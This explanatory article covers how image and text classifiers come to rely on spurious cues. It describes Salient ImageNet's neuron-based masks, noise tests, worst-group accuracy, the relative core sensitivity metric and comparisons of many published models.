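# Testing image and text models for reliance on spurious cues: Salient ImageNet, SpuCo and CheckList-style tests

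## What does it mean for a model to rely on a shortcut, and how can that be tested?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task with cues that merely accompany the right answer in their training data. An image classifier can learn to label a picture "duck" from the water behind the bird. A language model trained to judge whether two sentences contradict each other can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a word such as "never" appears. Such models score well on new data from the same source and fail when the cue is missing or accompanies a different answer.

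*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The term covers cases that researchers had already described as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but took its answers from the questioner's face. The paper gives the example of a small neural network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places. At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since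 the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network used.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential early case, a network trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; random guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana.

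Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It had learned to detect, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Later accounts, including that of Geirhos and colleagues, tend to confuse the two networks and say that the pneumonia model looked at the token. The heatmaps show only that the token was available as a cue. Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence of a shortcut. It used training samples that differed only in how far apart the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were. With equal rates, the pneumonia model scored 0.739 on X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The pattern recurred during the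 pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

### The basic terms

A **core feature** is part of what makes a label correct, such as the bird's body for the label "duck". A **spurious feature**, or spurious cue, often occurs with a label in the data but is not part of what makes it correct. Singla and Feizi (2021) make this distinction for photographs in *Salient Imagenet*, giving fingers in "band aid" pictures as an example of a spurious feature. A **shortcut** is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works on data like the training data, but fails where the feature and the label no longer occur together.

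Which features are core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with images of landbirds and waterbirds. The background is spurious if the model is supposed to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if it is supposed to classify them by habitat, the background is core and the bird's features are spurious. Statistics alone therefore cannot determine which features are core, so every test for shortcuts requires someone to decide first what the label means.

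**Ordinary training**, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, fits a model to lower its average error over all training examples. For a model f and n training examples, each with an input x and a label y, it minimises

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

where ℓ, the loss, is a number that grows with the error on one example, and the sum runs over all n. Nothing in this expression separates core from spurious features. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain, a model that minimises it will favour a spurious feature if the feature correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn.

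A **group** consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two kinds of background make four groups.

### Cows, camels and the held-out set

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

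In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few cow pictures through a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" and no animal. Later papers sometimes wrongly cite this as an experimental result. The paper's systematic tests measured how well a classifier recognised wild animals in pictures from automatic cameras. The classifier erred on 19.06% of pictures from camera sites in the training data and on 41.04% from new sites. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error at new sites was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so the scenery outside the crop cannot account for the whole gap.

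In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, half show cows and half show camels, and 95% have the animal's usual background. One model uses only the background, while another uses only the animal and gets 80% right regardless of the background.

| Group | Pictures | Background model: correct | Animal model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 (100%) | 380 (80%) |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 (0%) | 20 (80%) |
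| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 (100%) | 380 (80%) |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 (0%) | 20 (80%) |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) |

People usually choose between two models by comparing their accuracy on a held-out set, which comes from the same source as the training data but wasn't used in training. This set has the same 95-to-5 mix of groups, and average accuracy weights each group by its size. The background model gets only the 5% of pictures with unusual backgrounds wrong, so it scores 95%, 15 points more than the animal model. It would score higher on any set where more than 80% of the pictures show the usual background. Collecting more pictures from the same source wouldn't change this, because the mix would stay the same. If each animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the background model would score 50% and the animal model still 80%.

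Arjovsky and colleagues add that the routine practice of shuffling all the data before splitting them makes the problem worse. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unstable cue, but that difference is lost when the two collections are shuffled together.

**Worst-group accuracy** takes the group sizes out of the score. For a model f and a set of groups G,

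WG(f) = the minimum, over all groups g in G, of (1/|g|) · Σ 1[f(x) = y]

where |g| is the number of test examples in the group, the sum runs over those examples, and 1[f(x) = y] counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In words, one computes the accuracy in each group and keeps the lowest. The background model's group accuracies are 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The animal model's is 80%, and the ranking turns over. The price is a noisier number: with 25 pictures in the smallest groups, a single picture moves the group's accuracy by four points.

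Real networks show the same split, though less starkly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified the training pictures almost perfectly, including those in the rare groups, so this weakness could not be detected from its training error. In the same study, a language model that judged pairs of sentences, with negation words as the spurious cue, had an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

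### Correlation, reliance and harm

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that sampling creates, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature. A model can use either kind as a shortcut, but the presence of a correlation in the data doesn't show that the model relies on it.

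**Reliance** is a property of the model, the degree to which its output depends on a given feature. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) separated reliance from correlation by training networks on pictures made of two small images, one above the other. The lower image, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. The upper image was spurious but matched the label perfectly. In one version it was an airplane or a car, and in another it was a handwritten 0 or 1. A standard network trained on either version classified more than 99% of held-out pictures correctly. Murali and colleagues then blanked out the upper half. The network trained with airplanes and cars still scored 98.95%, while the one trained with digits fell to 50.75%, about chance.

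The correlation was perfect in both versions, but the network hardly relied on the spurious cue in one and relied on it almost totally in the other. Murali and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. By their measure, digits are easier for the network than clothes, while airplanes and cars are harder. Results can also vary between training runs with the same dataset and network design. In another version, where the spurious cue included a small white patch, accuracy after blanking averaged 68.78% over four training runs, with a spread of about 20 points.

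The harm a shortcut does depends on where the model is used. Suppose the two cow-and-camel models sort an archive with the same 95 to 5 mix as the training pictures. The background model makes 50 mistakes per thousand pictures and the animal model makes 200, so relying entirely on a spurious cue does less damage here than using the right cue poorly. But on a farm that keeps camels on grass, the background model gets every camel wrong.

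Some papers define harm differently. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) notes that people use context too, and calls a spurious feature harmful when it is enough to trigger a label without the labelled object in the picture, such as when a model labels a bird feeder "hummingbird". *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of backgrounds and labels, uses the same criterion. By this standard, the background model's reliance on meadows is harmful even in the archive, since it would call an empty meadow a cow. Murali and colleagues call a cue harmful when it makes the training task easier for a given model, which is closer to a prediction that the model will rely on the cue than to harm in the ordinary sense.

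A shortcut can also do harm without lowering accuracy at a new site. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube might do well at every hospital with the same practice. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients it was meant to find because they have not yet been treated.

The literature often uses "spurious" for these different problems without distinguishing them. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found several reasons for objecting to a correlation: it fails to generalise (44% of papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it does harm (28%), or a human would not use it (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one reason. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is the standard meaning in statistics. A benchmark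 for "spurious correlations" may therefore measure any of these, and its score has to be interpreted according to which one it measures.

### Three ways to test for reliance

One strategy is to alter part of the input and measure the change in accuracy. If a model gets worse at recognizing cows when noise covers the grass but not when it covers the cow, the model depends on the grass. Murali and colleagues blanked out half the picture, while Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet adds noise to regions of ordinary photographs. The test requires a map of each picture showing which pixels belong to a core or a spurious feature. With these maps, it works on any trained image classifier. It suits cues confined to part of the picture, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss non-spatial cues, such as a person's gender.

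Another strategy is to compare accuracy across groups without changing the inputs, as in the cow-and-camel table. This requires group labels, so someone must name the cue in advance and record whether it is present in each test example. It also requires examples of the unusual combinations, which can be scarce. Of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, 56 show a waterbird on land. If a cue always accompanies its label, the unusual groups are empty, and no comparison is possible until someone makes or finds the missing pictures. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) build a known cue into the pictures in their SpuCo datasets and report the gap between worst-group and average accuracy in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They weight each group in the average by its share of the training data, so that the average estimates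 performance on more data of the same kind.

The remaining strategy is to write new inputs, or edit existing ones, and check whether the model behaves as it should. If the same cow is pasted onto sand, an image model should still answer "cow". A sentiment model should still label a complaint about an airline negative after the city in it is changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that held-out sets contain the same biases as the training data, so it presents CheckList, a method and software tool that organises such checks for language models. The tester must specify in advance how the model should behave, but doesn't need marked regions or group labels. Many edits don't even require a correct answer, because the check compares two outputs of the same model. Since the checks need only the model's outputs, Ribeiro and colleagues could test the commercial sentiment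 services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon without access to their training data or internal workings.

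## How does Salient ImageNet decide which features are spurious?

Researchers have to find the spurious part of a photograph before they can add noise to it. For their dataset, Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi took candidate cues from inside a trained network and asked people only to judge them. Earlier projects asked people to think of possible spurious cues and then mark them in each picture. That takes too much work for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers most often use to train and compare image classifiers, because it has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training pictures in each. It also misses every cue that nobody thought of.

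### Neurons as detectors

The network is a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier with 50 layers. Just before its output, it reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. For each class, it multiplies these numbers by that class's learned weights and adds the products. It predicts the class with the highest total. A neuron that is active mainly on pictures containing water can serve as a water detector, although nobody trained it to be one.

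It is hard to tell what a neuron in an ordinary network detects. Singla and Feizi therefore used an adversarially trained network, which learned from pictures with small alterations chosen to make it misclassify them. Earlier research had found that neurons in such "robust" networks often correspond to things people can recognise. Editing a picture to raise the activation of one of these neurons produces visible changes, whereas doing the same with an ordinary network often produces noise. The robust network was less accurate, however, and in the tests in *Spurious Features Everywhere* it classified 57.9% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

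Nobody could inspect 2,048 neurons for each of 1,000 classes, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by an importance score. For class i and neuron j,

IV(i, j) = r̄(i, j) · w(i, j)

where r̄(i, j) is the neuron's mean activation over the training pictures that the network assigns to class i, and w(i, j) is the neuron's weight for that class. Because the total for a class is the sum of such products plus a constant, the score is the neuron's average contribution to the total. A neuron with a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a mean activation of 1.2 scores 0.6. Only the five highest-scoring neurons for each class went on to human judges.

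An earlier method picked the neurons that best predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that this fails in the most worrying case. If a network gets every duck right because of the water, it makes no mistakes to predict, so the method misses the water neuron.

### The vote

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged each pair of class and neuron. They saw a description of the class, with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three sample photographs. They also saw the five images that most activated the neuron, out of those the network had assigned to the class. Each image appeared in three versions: unaltered, with a heatmap laid over it, and with the pattern that activates the neuron amplified.

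The heatmap comes from the layer before the 2,048 numbers, where each neuron has a grid of values, one for each part of the picture. The neuron's activation is the average of these values. The grid is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and stretched to the size of the picture to make a **neural activation map**, which the heatmap shows in colour, with the highest values in red. The grid is only 7 by 7 for a picture of the standard size, so the red area has soft edges and can extend past the outline of an object. In one picture, it covered both a cougar and some wires. The amplified version helps in such cases. To make it, a program changes the picture in 25 steps to raise the neuron's activation. Here, the changes made it clear that the neuron responded to the wires.

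The workers then chose whether the red area lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. If at least three of the five chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious for that class; otherwise it counted as core. Workers also rated their confidence and wrote a reason. Their reasons contain the word "highlighted", the task's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. This fits their instructions to use the amplified pictures only when the heatmap was unclear, but it means the labels depend mostly on where a coarse red patch appeared to fall.

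In practice, Salient ImageNet treats a feature as spurious if it is not part of the object. Singla and Feizi first tried a definition closer to the word's ordinary meaning, telling workers that an attribute was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked dogs' limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final wording asks whether the attribute is part of the object, which makes limbs core and the judgement simple enough to automate. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) suggest replacing the workers with software that outlines the object and flags a neuron if most of its activation map lies outside the outline.

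### From five pictures to a million masks

Five labelled pictures are too few to be of much use for testing a model, so Singla and Feizi extended the label to the 65 pictures on which the neuron was most active, about 5% of the class's training pictures. They used the neuron's activation map for each picture as that picture's **mask**, which gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1 for how strongly it belongs to the marked feature.

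Salient ImageNet assumes that a neuron that responds to water in its top five pictures still responds to water in the 65th. To test this, the study collected five new judgements for each spurious feature. Workers saw heatmaps and pictures for the five of the 65 that activated the neuron most and the five that activated it least, and decided whether both sets focused on the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), a majority said yes. The study did not check core features this way. Agreement on the focus also doesn't show that a mask covers the whole cue, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may not.

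The 232 classes in this first dataset were chosen because an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 did especially well or especially badly on them. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, added the other 768 classes and called the result Salient ImageNet-1M.

| | Salient ImageNet | Salient ImageNet-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and neuron | 1,160 | 5,000 |
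| Core pairs | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five features spurious | 3 | 15 |
| Pictures per pair in the validation | 65 | 260 |
| Core pairs that passed | not tested | 96.48% |
| Spurious pairs that passed | 95% | 86.83% |

The choice of classes made a modest difference. At least one spurious feature turned up in 40% of the original classes and in about 34% of the added ones. (The published counts don't quite match: 160 spurious pairs from the original classes and 468 from the rest make 628, not 630.)

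The lower pass rate for spurious features partly reflects a harder test. Workers now compared 15 heatmaps drawn from the top 260 pictures, a fifth of the class, and also had to flag any that looked out of place. The pass mark is a majority of the five workers in the paper's main text but at least four in its appendix. The harder test is only part of the reason, since core features passed the same test far more often. A likely reason for that gap is that every otter has fur but only some are in water, so a ranking by water runs out of good examples sooner.

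The "1M" in the name refers to the number of masks. The 4,216 core pairs that passed have 260 pictures each, which gives 1,096,160 masks on 565,950 different pictures. The project's website, the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, offers 6,405,835 masks, five for every ImageNet training picture. Only about a fifth of these belong to pairs that passed and to pictures within the range the workers sampled. The rest include many masks for pictures that barely activate the neuron, so they may not mark any particular feature.

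To test models, Singla and colleagues set aside the top 65 pictures for each pair, 226,946 in all. These are well inside the sampled range, though the set includes the pairs that failed validation. Most ImageNet classifiers have already trained on these pictures, because they all come from ImageNet's training data. Scores therefore reflect how a model handles familiar pictures more than how accurate it is on new ones.

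The original dataset had three classes in which all five features were spurious: space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. A classifier could score well on these classes while hardly using the object itself. For *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected outlines of the objects in the 15 such classes of the larger dataset. The objects were smaller and further from the centre of the picture than those in a set of ordinary classes such as cars and birds. This may explain some of the votes, because when an object fills little of the frame, most of what a network can learn from lies around it.

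### Mountains and matchsticks

Salient ImageNet labels pairs of class and neuron, so the same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. Singla and colleagues show a neuron that probably detects mountains and is spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex" but core for "volcano", "valley" and "mountains". Wang and colleagues give a similar example with flowers, which are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

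Singla and colleagues call the mountain case surprising and take it as a sign that networks struggle to tell which patterns are essential to a class. The double label alone doesn't show this, because a good classifier also needs to detect mountains to recognise volcanoes. The fault is in the weight that connects the detector to "ski". The neuron may also detect more than one thing. *Spurious Features Everywhere* notes that the network has only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, and that some neurons carry both labels even though the pictures behind the two labels look quite different.

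Some of the votes were also close. Wang and colleagues reproduce the votes on another neuron for "Alpine ibex", a wild goat that lives on steep slopes. Three workers thought the red area was on the mountain or the background, and two thought it was on the animal, so the feature was labelled spurious. A user who takes only the final label from the dataset cannot tell this case from a unanimous one.

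Under the workers' rule, a flame is a spurious feature for the matchstick class because it isn't part of a matchstick. But a flame is good evidence that a matchstick is present, and its glare can hide the stick, so an ideal classifier would probably use it. Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of the stick lies outside the frame. The network classified it correctly, with the flame neuron much more active than usual and the neurons for the matchstick itself much less active.

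The formal definition that Singla and Feizi give in an appendix helps to explain how a cue can be both spurious and useful. It requires that, once the core features are known, the spurious ones carry no further information about the label:

P(label | core, spurious) = P(label | core)

The flame adds nothing when the whole matchstick is in view, but it may be the best evidence left when the stick is out of frame and the core features are not known. Under this definition, a model may use spurious features but shouldn't need them when it can see the object. Singla and Feizi call even this definition incomplete, because other factors can link the object to its surroundings.

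To see how often spurious cues help, Singla and colleagues compared the images that the same robust network wrongly assigned to each class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher activation on the spurious neurons and lower activation on the core neurons, so the spurious cues contributed to the errors. For example, the network called a fireboat an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious cues helped to separate true examples from false ones. Other classes showed neither pattern. Cues that the workers labelled spurious thus hurt more often than they helped in this comparison, but Singla and colleagues advise against removing all of them without checking each class.

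### What the procedure misses

Five neurons per class is a small sample. In the original dataset, Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank from first to fifth, and more at the fourth and fifth than at higher ranks. There are probably others among neurons ranked below fifth.

The importance score also favours cues that appear in many pictures of a class. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by a separate team, gives the clearest evidence of what this leaves out. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, and part of one in another 15%. None of the five top neurons for "hummingbird" picked out the feeder, and the five tended to respond to similar pictures. The team instead used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most across a class's pictures, and one of these combinations isolated the feeder. They found graffiti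 for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala" in the same way, and showed that Salient ImageNet's own network relies on all three cues. Salient ImageNet's instructions had used graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that isn't part of the object, so its workers knew how to classify graffiti, but they were never asked about a neuron that showed it clearly enough.

Of the 100 classes in the team's test set, 46 have no spurious feature listed in Salient ImageNet. The team chose these 100 from classes where its own method had found a spurious feature, so the result doesn't show how often Salient ImageNet misses them across ImageNet as a whole. The team lists 322 spurious features in 233 classes, fewer than Salient ImageNet-1M, partly because it used a stricter standard. Its program started with a plain grey picture and changed it to excite the chosen pattern, and the team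 counted a feature only if the result showed mainly the cue and not the object. Salient ImageNet's amplified pictures start from photographs that already contain the cue, so they are weaker evidence that the network would respond to the cue alone. A class may still have a spurious feature even if neither catalogue lists one.

All the candidates also come from a single network, so the workers never see a cue that only other models use. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Salient ImageNet, reply that the useful patterns are in the data, so nearly all models will pick up the main ones. They add that adversarially trained networks rely more on spurious features than ordinary ones do, which should make them useful for finding such features. Their argument is plausible for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but less so for models trained on other data. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4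 to propose 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then tested several models that handle both images and text. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the cue with the largest effect was a net in one model, a fishing rod in another and reeds in a third. Some of this variation may be chance, but a list taken from one network could easily leave out the cue that most affects another.

Workers can judge only what a heatmap can locate, so the procedure may miss non-spatial cues such as race. Wang and colleagues found a partial way round this when they applied the procedure to other datasets, keeping the robust ImageNet network and retraining only its final weights. On Waterbirds, they found neurons that respond to land and water backgrounds, the cue built into that dataset. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they looked for cues to blond and brown hair. The heatmaps of some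 neurons fell on the face but could not show what about the face mattered. However, the people in the pictures that activated these neurons most appeared to be of one race and those in the pictures that activated them least of another, which suggested that the network was using skin colour to predict hair colour. Salient ImageNet's workers saw only the most activating pictures when they voted. Wang and colleagues also use the least activating ones to rank pictures by the strength of a spurious cue.

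## What does adding noise to part of an image show about a model?

Once a feature has a mask, a tester can damage that region of a photograph and count the extra mistakes a classifier makes. Singla and Feizi use Gaussian noise, which looks like the speckle in a photograph taken in poor light. For a picture x and a mask m, the noisy picture is

x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

Here z holds one random number for each value in the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A pixel with a mask value of 1 gets the full noise, one with 0.5 gets half as much, and one with 0 is unchanged. Most tests use σ = 0.25, a quarter of the distance from black to white.

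Singla and Feizi chose to add noise to the region because noise leaves the content of the picture recognisable and because cameras produce it too. Painting the region black would be simpler, but ImageNet classifiers did not train on pictures with black patches, so a drop in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar patch and not from the loss of the feature.

Singla and Feizi combined the results into two scores. For **core accuracy**, they took the images with at least one spurious mask, added noise to the spurious regions, measured accuracy in each class and averaged over the classes. They computed **spurious accuracy** the same way, using core masks and core regions. Each score is named after the features that the noise leaves intact. A model that relies on core features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. They call their definition of core accuracy incomplete because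 their method doesn't find every spurious feature.

### Noise on the duck and noise on the water

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training correctly classified 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks). Workers had labelled three of the class's five features as core, such as the bird's head, and two as spurious, such as the water. Adding noise to either spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to any core region lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

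Singla and Feizi found a similar pattern in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, but their criterion was looser. They counted a class if noise on any one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on any one core feature, so a class could count because of one unimportant core feature. A core feature is usually only one part of the object. If noise covers a drake's head, a small drop in accuracy may mean only that the network can still recognise the duck from its body.

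The spurious regions also tended to be larger, so they received more noise in total. For 15 of the classes, Singla and Feizi therefore compared the drops again with similar total noise, raising σ on the core region where necessary. Of the five classes shown in the table, "drake" has the smallest drop for the spurious region and the largest for the core region.

| Class | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, similar total noise |
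|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 46.2 points | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Drake | 41.5 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

Singla and Feizi report "similar trends" after this adjustment, which is true of 11 of the 15 classes. For "bulbul" the two drops became about equal, and for "jacamar", "house finch" and "coucal" the core region mattered more. The adjusted comparison isn't neutral either, because it puts stronger noise on a smaller area. The drake result holds with and without the adjustment, so it is much better evidence of a shortcut than the house finch result.

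Singla and Feizi also compared core and spurious accuracy for four classifiers, a ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50 and two EfficientNets. At every noise level, each classifier lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They concluded that the models did not distinguish between core and spurious regions.

### Repairing the scores

In their 2022 paper, Singla and colleagues found three faults in this comparison. The two accuracies were measured on different pictures, because one used only pictures with a spurious mask and the other only pictures with a core mask. The spurious masks also failed the workers' checks more often, so they were less reliable. Finally, the masks could overlap. In one example, the mask for a background cue covered much of the object, so noise meant for the background was also added to the object.

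The revised scores use only core masks. For each picture that has any, a program merges them by taking the highest value at each pixel. It then enlarges, or dilates, the result, because the masks often fail to cover the whole object. Each round of dilation replaces a pixel's value with the highest value within two pixels in any direction. After 15 rounds, the mask can have grown by 30 pixels on every side, in a picture 224 pixels wide. With c for the dilated mask, the noisy pictures are

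core accuracy: x + σ · (z ⊙ (1 − c))

spurious accuracy: x + σ · (z ⊙ c)

A pixel with a mask value of 0.8 gets 20% of the noise in the test for core accuracy and 80% in the test for spurious accuracy. Both tests now use the same images, and the regions are complements of each other. Core accuracy now measures how well a model does when noise covers everything outside the core region, rather than how well it does without certain named cues.

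### Relative core sensitivity

A model that tolerates noise well will score high on both tests, so the gap between its scores will be small whichever features it relies on. **Relative core sensitivity** (RCS) corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced the formula under the name relative foreground sensitivity.

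Let C be core accuracy, S spurious accuracy and a their average, (C + S)/2. If a is fixed, C can rise only as much as S falls, so the gap can grow until one of them reaches its limit:

- If a is 0.5 or less, S reaches 0 first. C is then 2a, and so is the gap.
- If a is 0.5 or more, C reaches 1 first. S is then 2a − 1, and the gap is 2(1 − a).

The largest possible gap is always the smaller of these two values, which gives

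RCS = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

The score runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the model is equally accurate whether the noise is on the core region or elsewhere. Higher values mean that noise on the core region lowers accuracy more.

A ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The average of the two is 32.07%, and the gap between them is 39.90 points. The largest possible gap with that average is 64.14 points, so RCS is 39.90/64.14, or about 0.62.

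### Forty-two models compared

Singla and colleagues computed RCS for 42 ready-made models, all at σ = 0.25. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, averaged 0.41. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and relate every patch to the others, averaged 0.23. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
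|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (convolutional) | 83.8% | 81.2% | 36.9% | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| ViT-T/16 (transformer) | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.6% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 0.22 |
| ConViT-B/16 (transformer) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer, zero-shot) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

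The two lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.14, belong to transformers from CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions. CLIP classifies pictures "zero-shot", by comparing them with short descriptions of the classes, and needs no training on ImageNet's labels. Singla and colleagues conjecture that using text makes such models more vulnerable to spurious cues.

Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers score lower because they lack the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. Their results suggest that training matters too. When trained without labels, using DINO and MoCo-v3, transformers scored between 0.29 and 0.34, and ResNets scored 0.28 and 0.34. Most of the other transformers had trained on heavily altered pictures. Singla and colleagues wonder whether such alterations damage the core regions and so teach a network to use the rest of the image, but they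 stress that this needs detailed experiments. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) tested transformers by removing parts of the image representation one at a time instead of adding noise. The training method substantially affected reliance on spurious cues even when the architecture was the same.

Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. This surprised Singla and colleagues, since such training is meant to make models more reliable. The whole decline comes from two networks trained against larger alterations, which both scored 0.31. Two networks trained against smaller alterations scored 0.42 and 0.48, slightly higher than the same networks without adversarial training.

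All these models date from early 2022 or before, so the figures are not a guide to current models. Later measurements of RCS cover fewer types of network. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. RCS fell as the limit on alterations rose when the training limited an alteration's total size, but not when it limited the change to each pixel value separately.

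Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain this by considering an attacker who tries to mislead the model by changing its input. If the total change is limited and the model uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate the whole change on those features. If the model also uses spurious features, the attacker has to spread the change more thinly, so training against such attacks favors using both. This advantage usually disappears when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, because changing one pixel no longer reduces how much the attacker can change the others. They demonstrated the effect in a simple linear model, so it is only a likely explanation for what happens in deep networks.

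### Training with noise outside the core

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training, in a method they call core risk minimisation. It minimises a model's average error on pictures with noise outside the core region, instead of the original pictures. In practice, they added the noise to about half of the training batches and also penalised the model's sensitivity to small changes in pixels outside the core.

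| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise only | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Noise and penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. (These scores are not comparable with those of the 42 ready-made models, most of which had already trained on the test pictures.)

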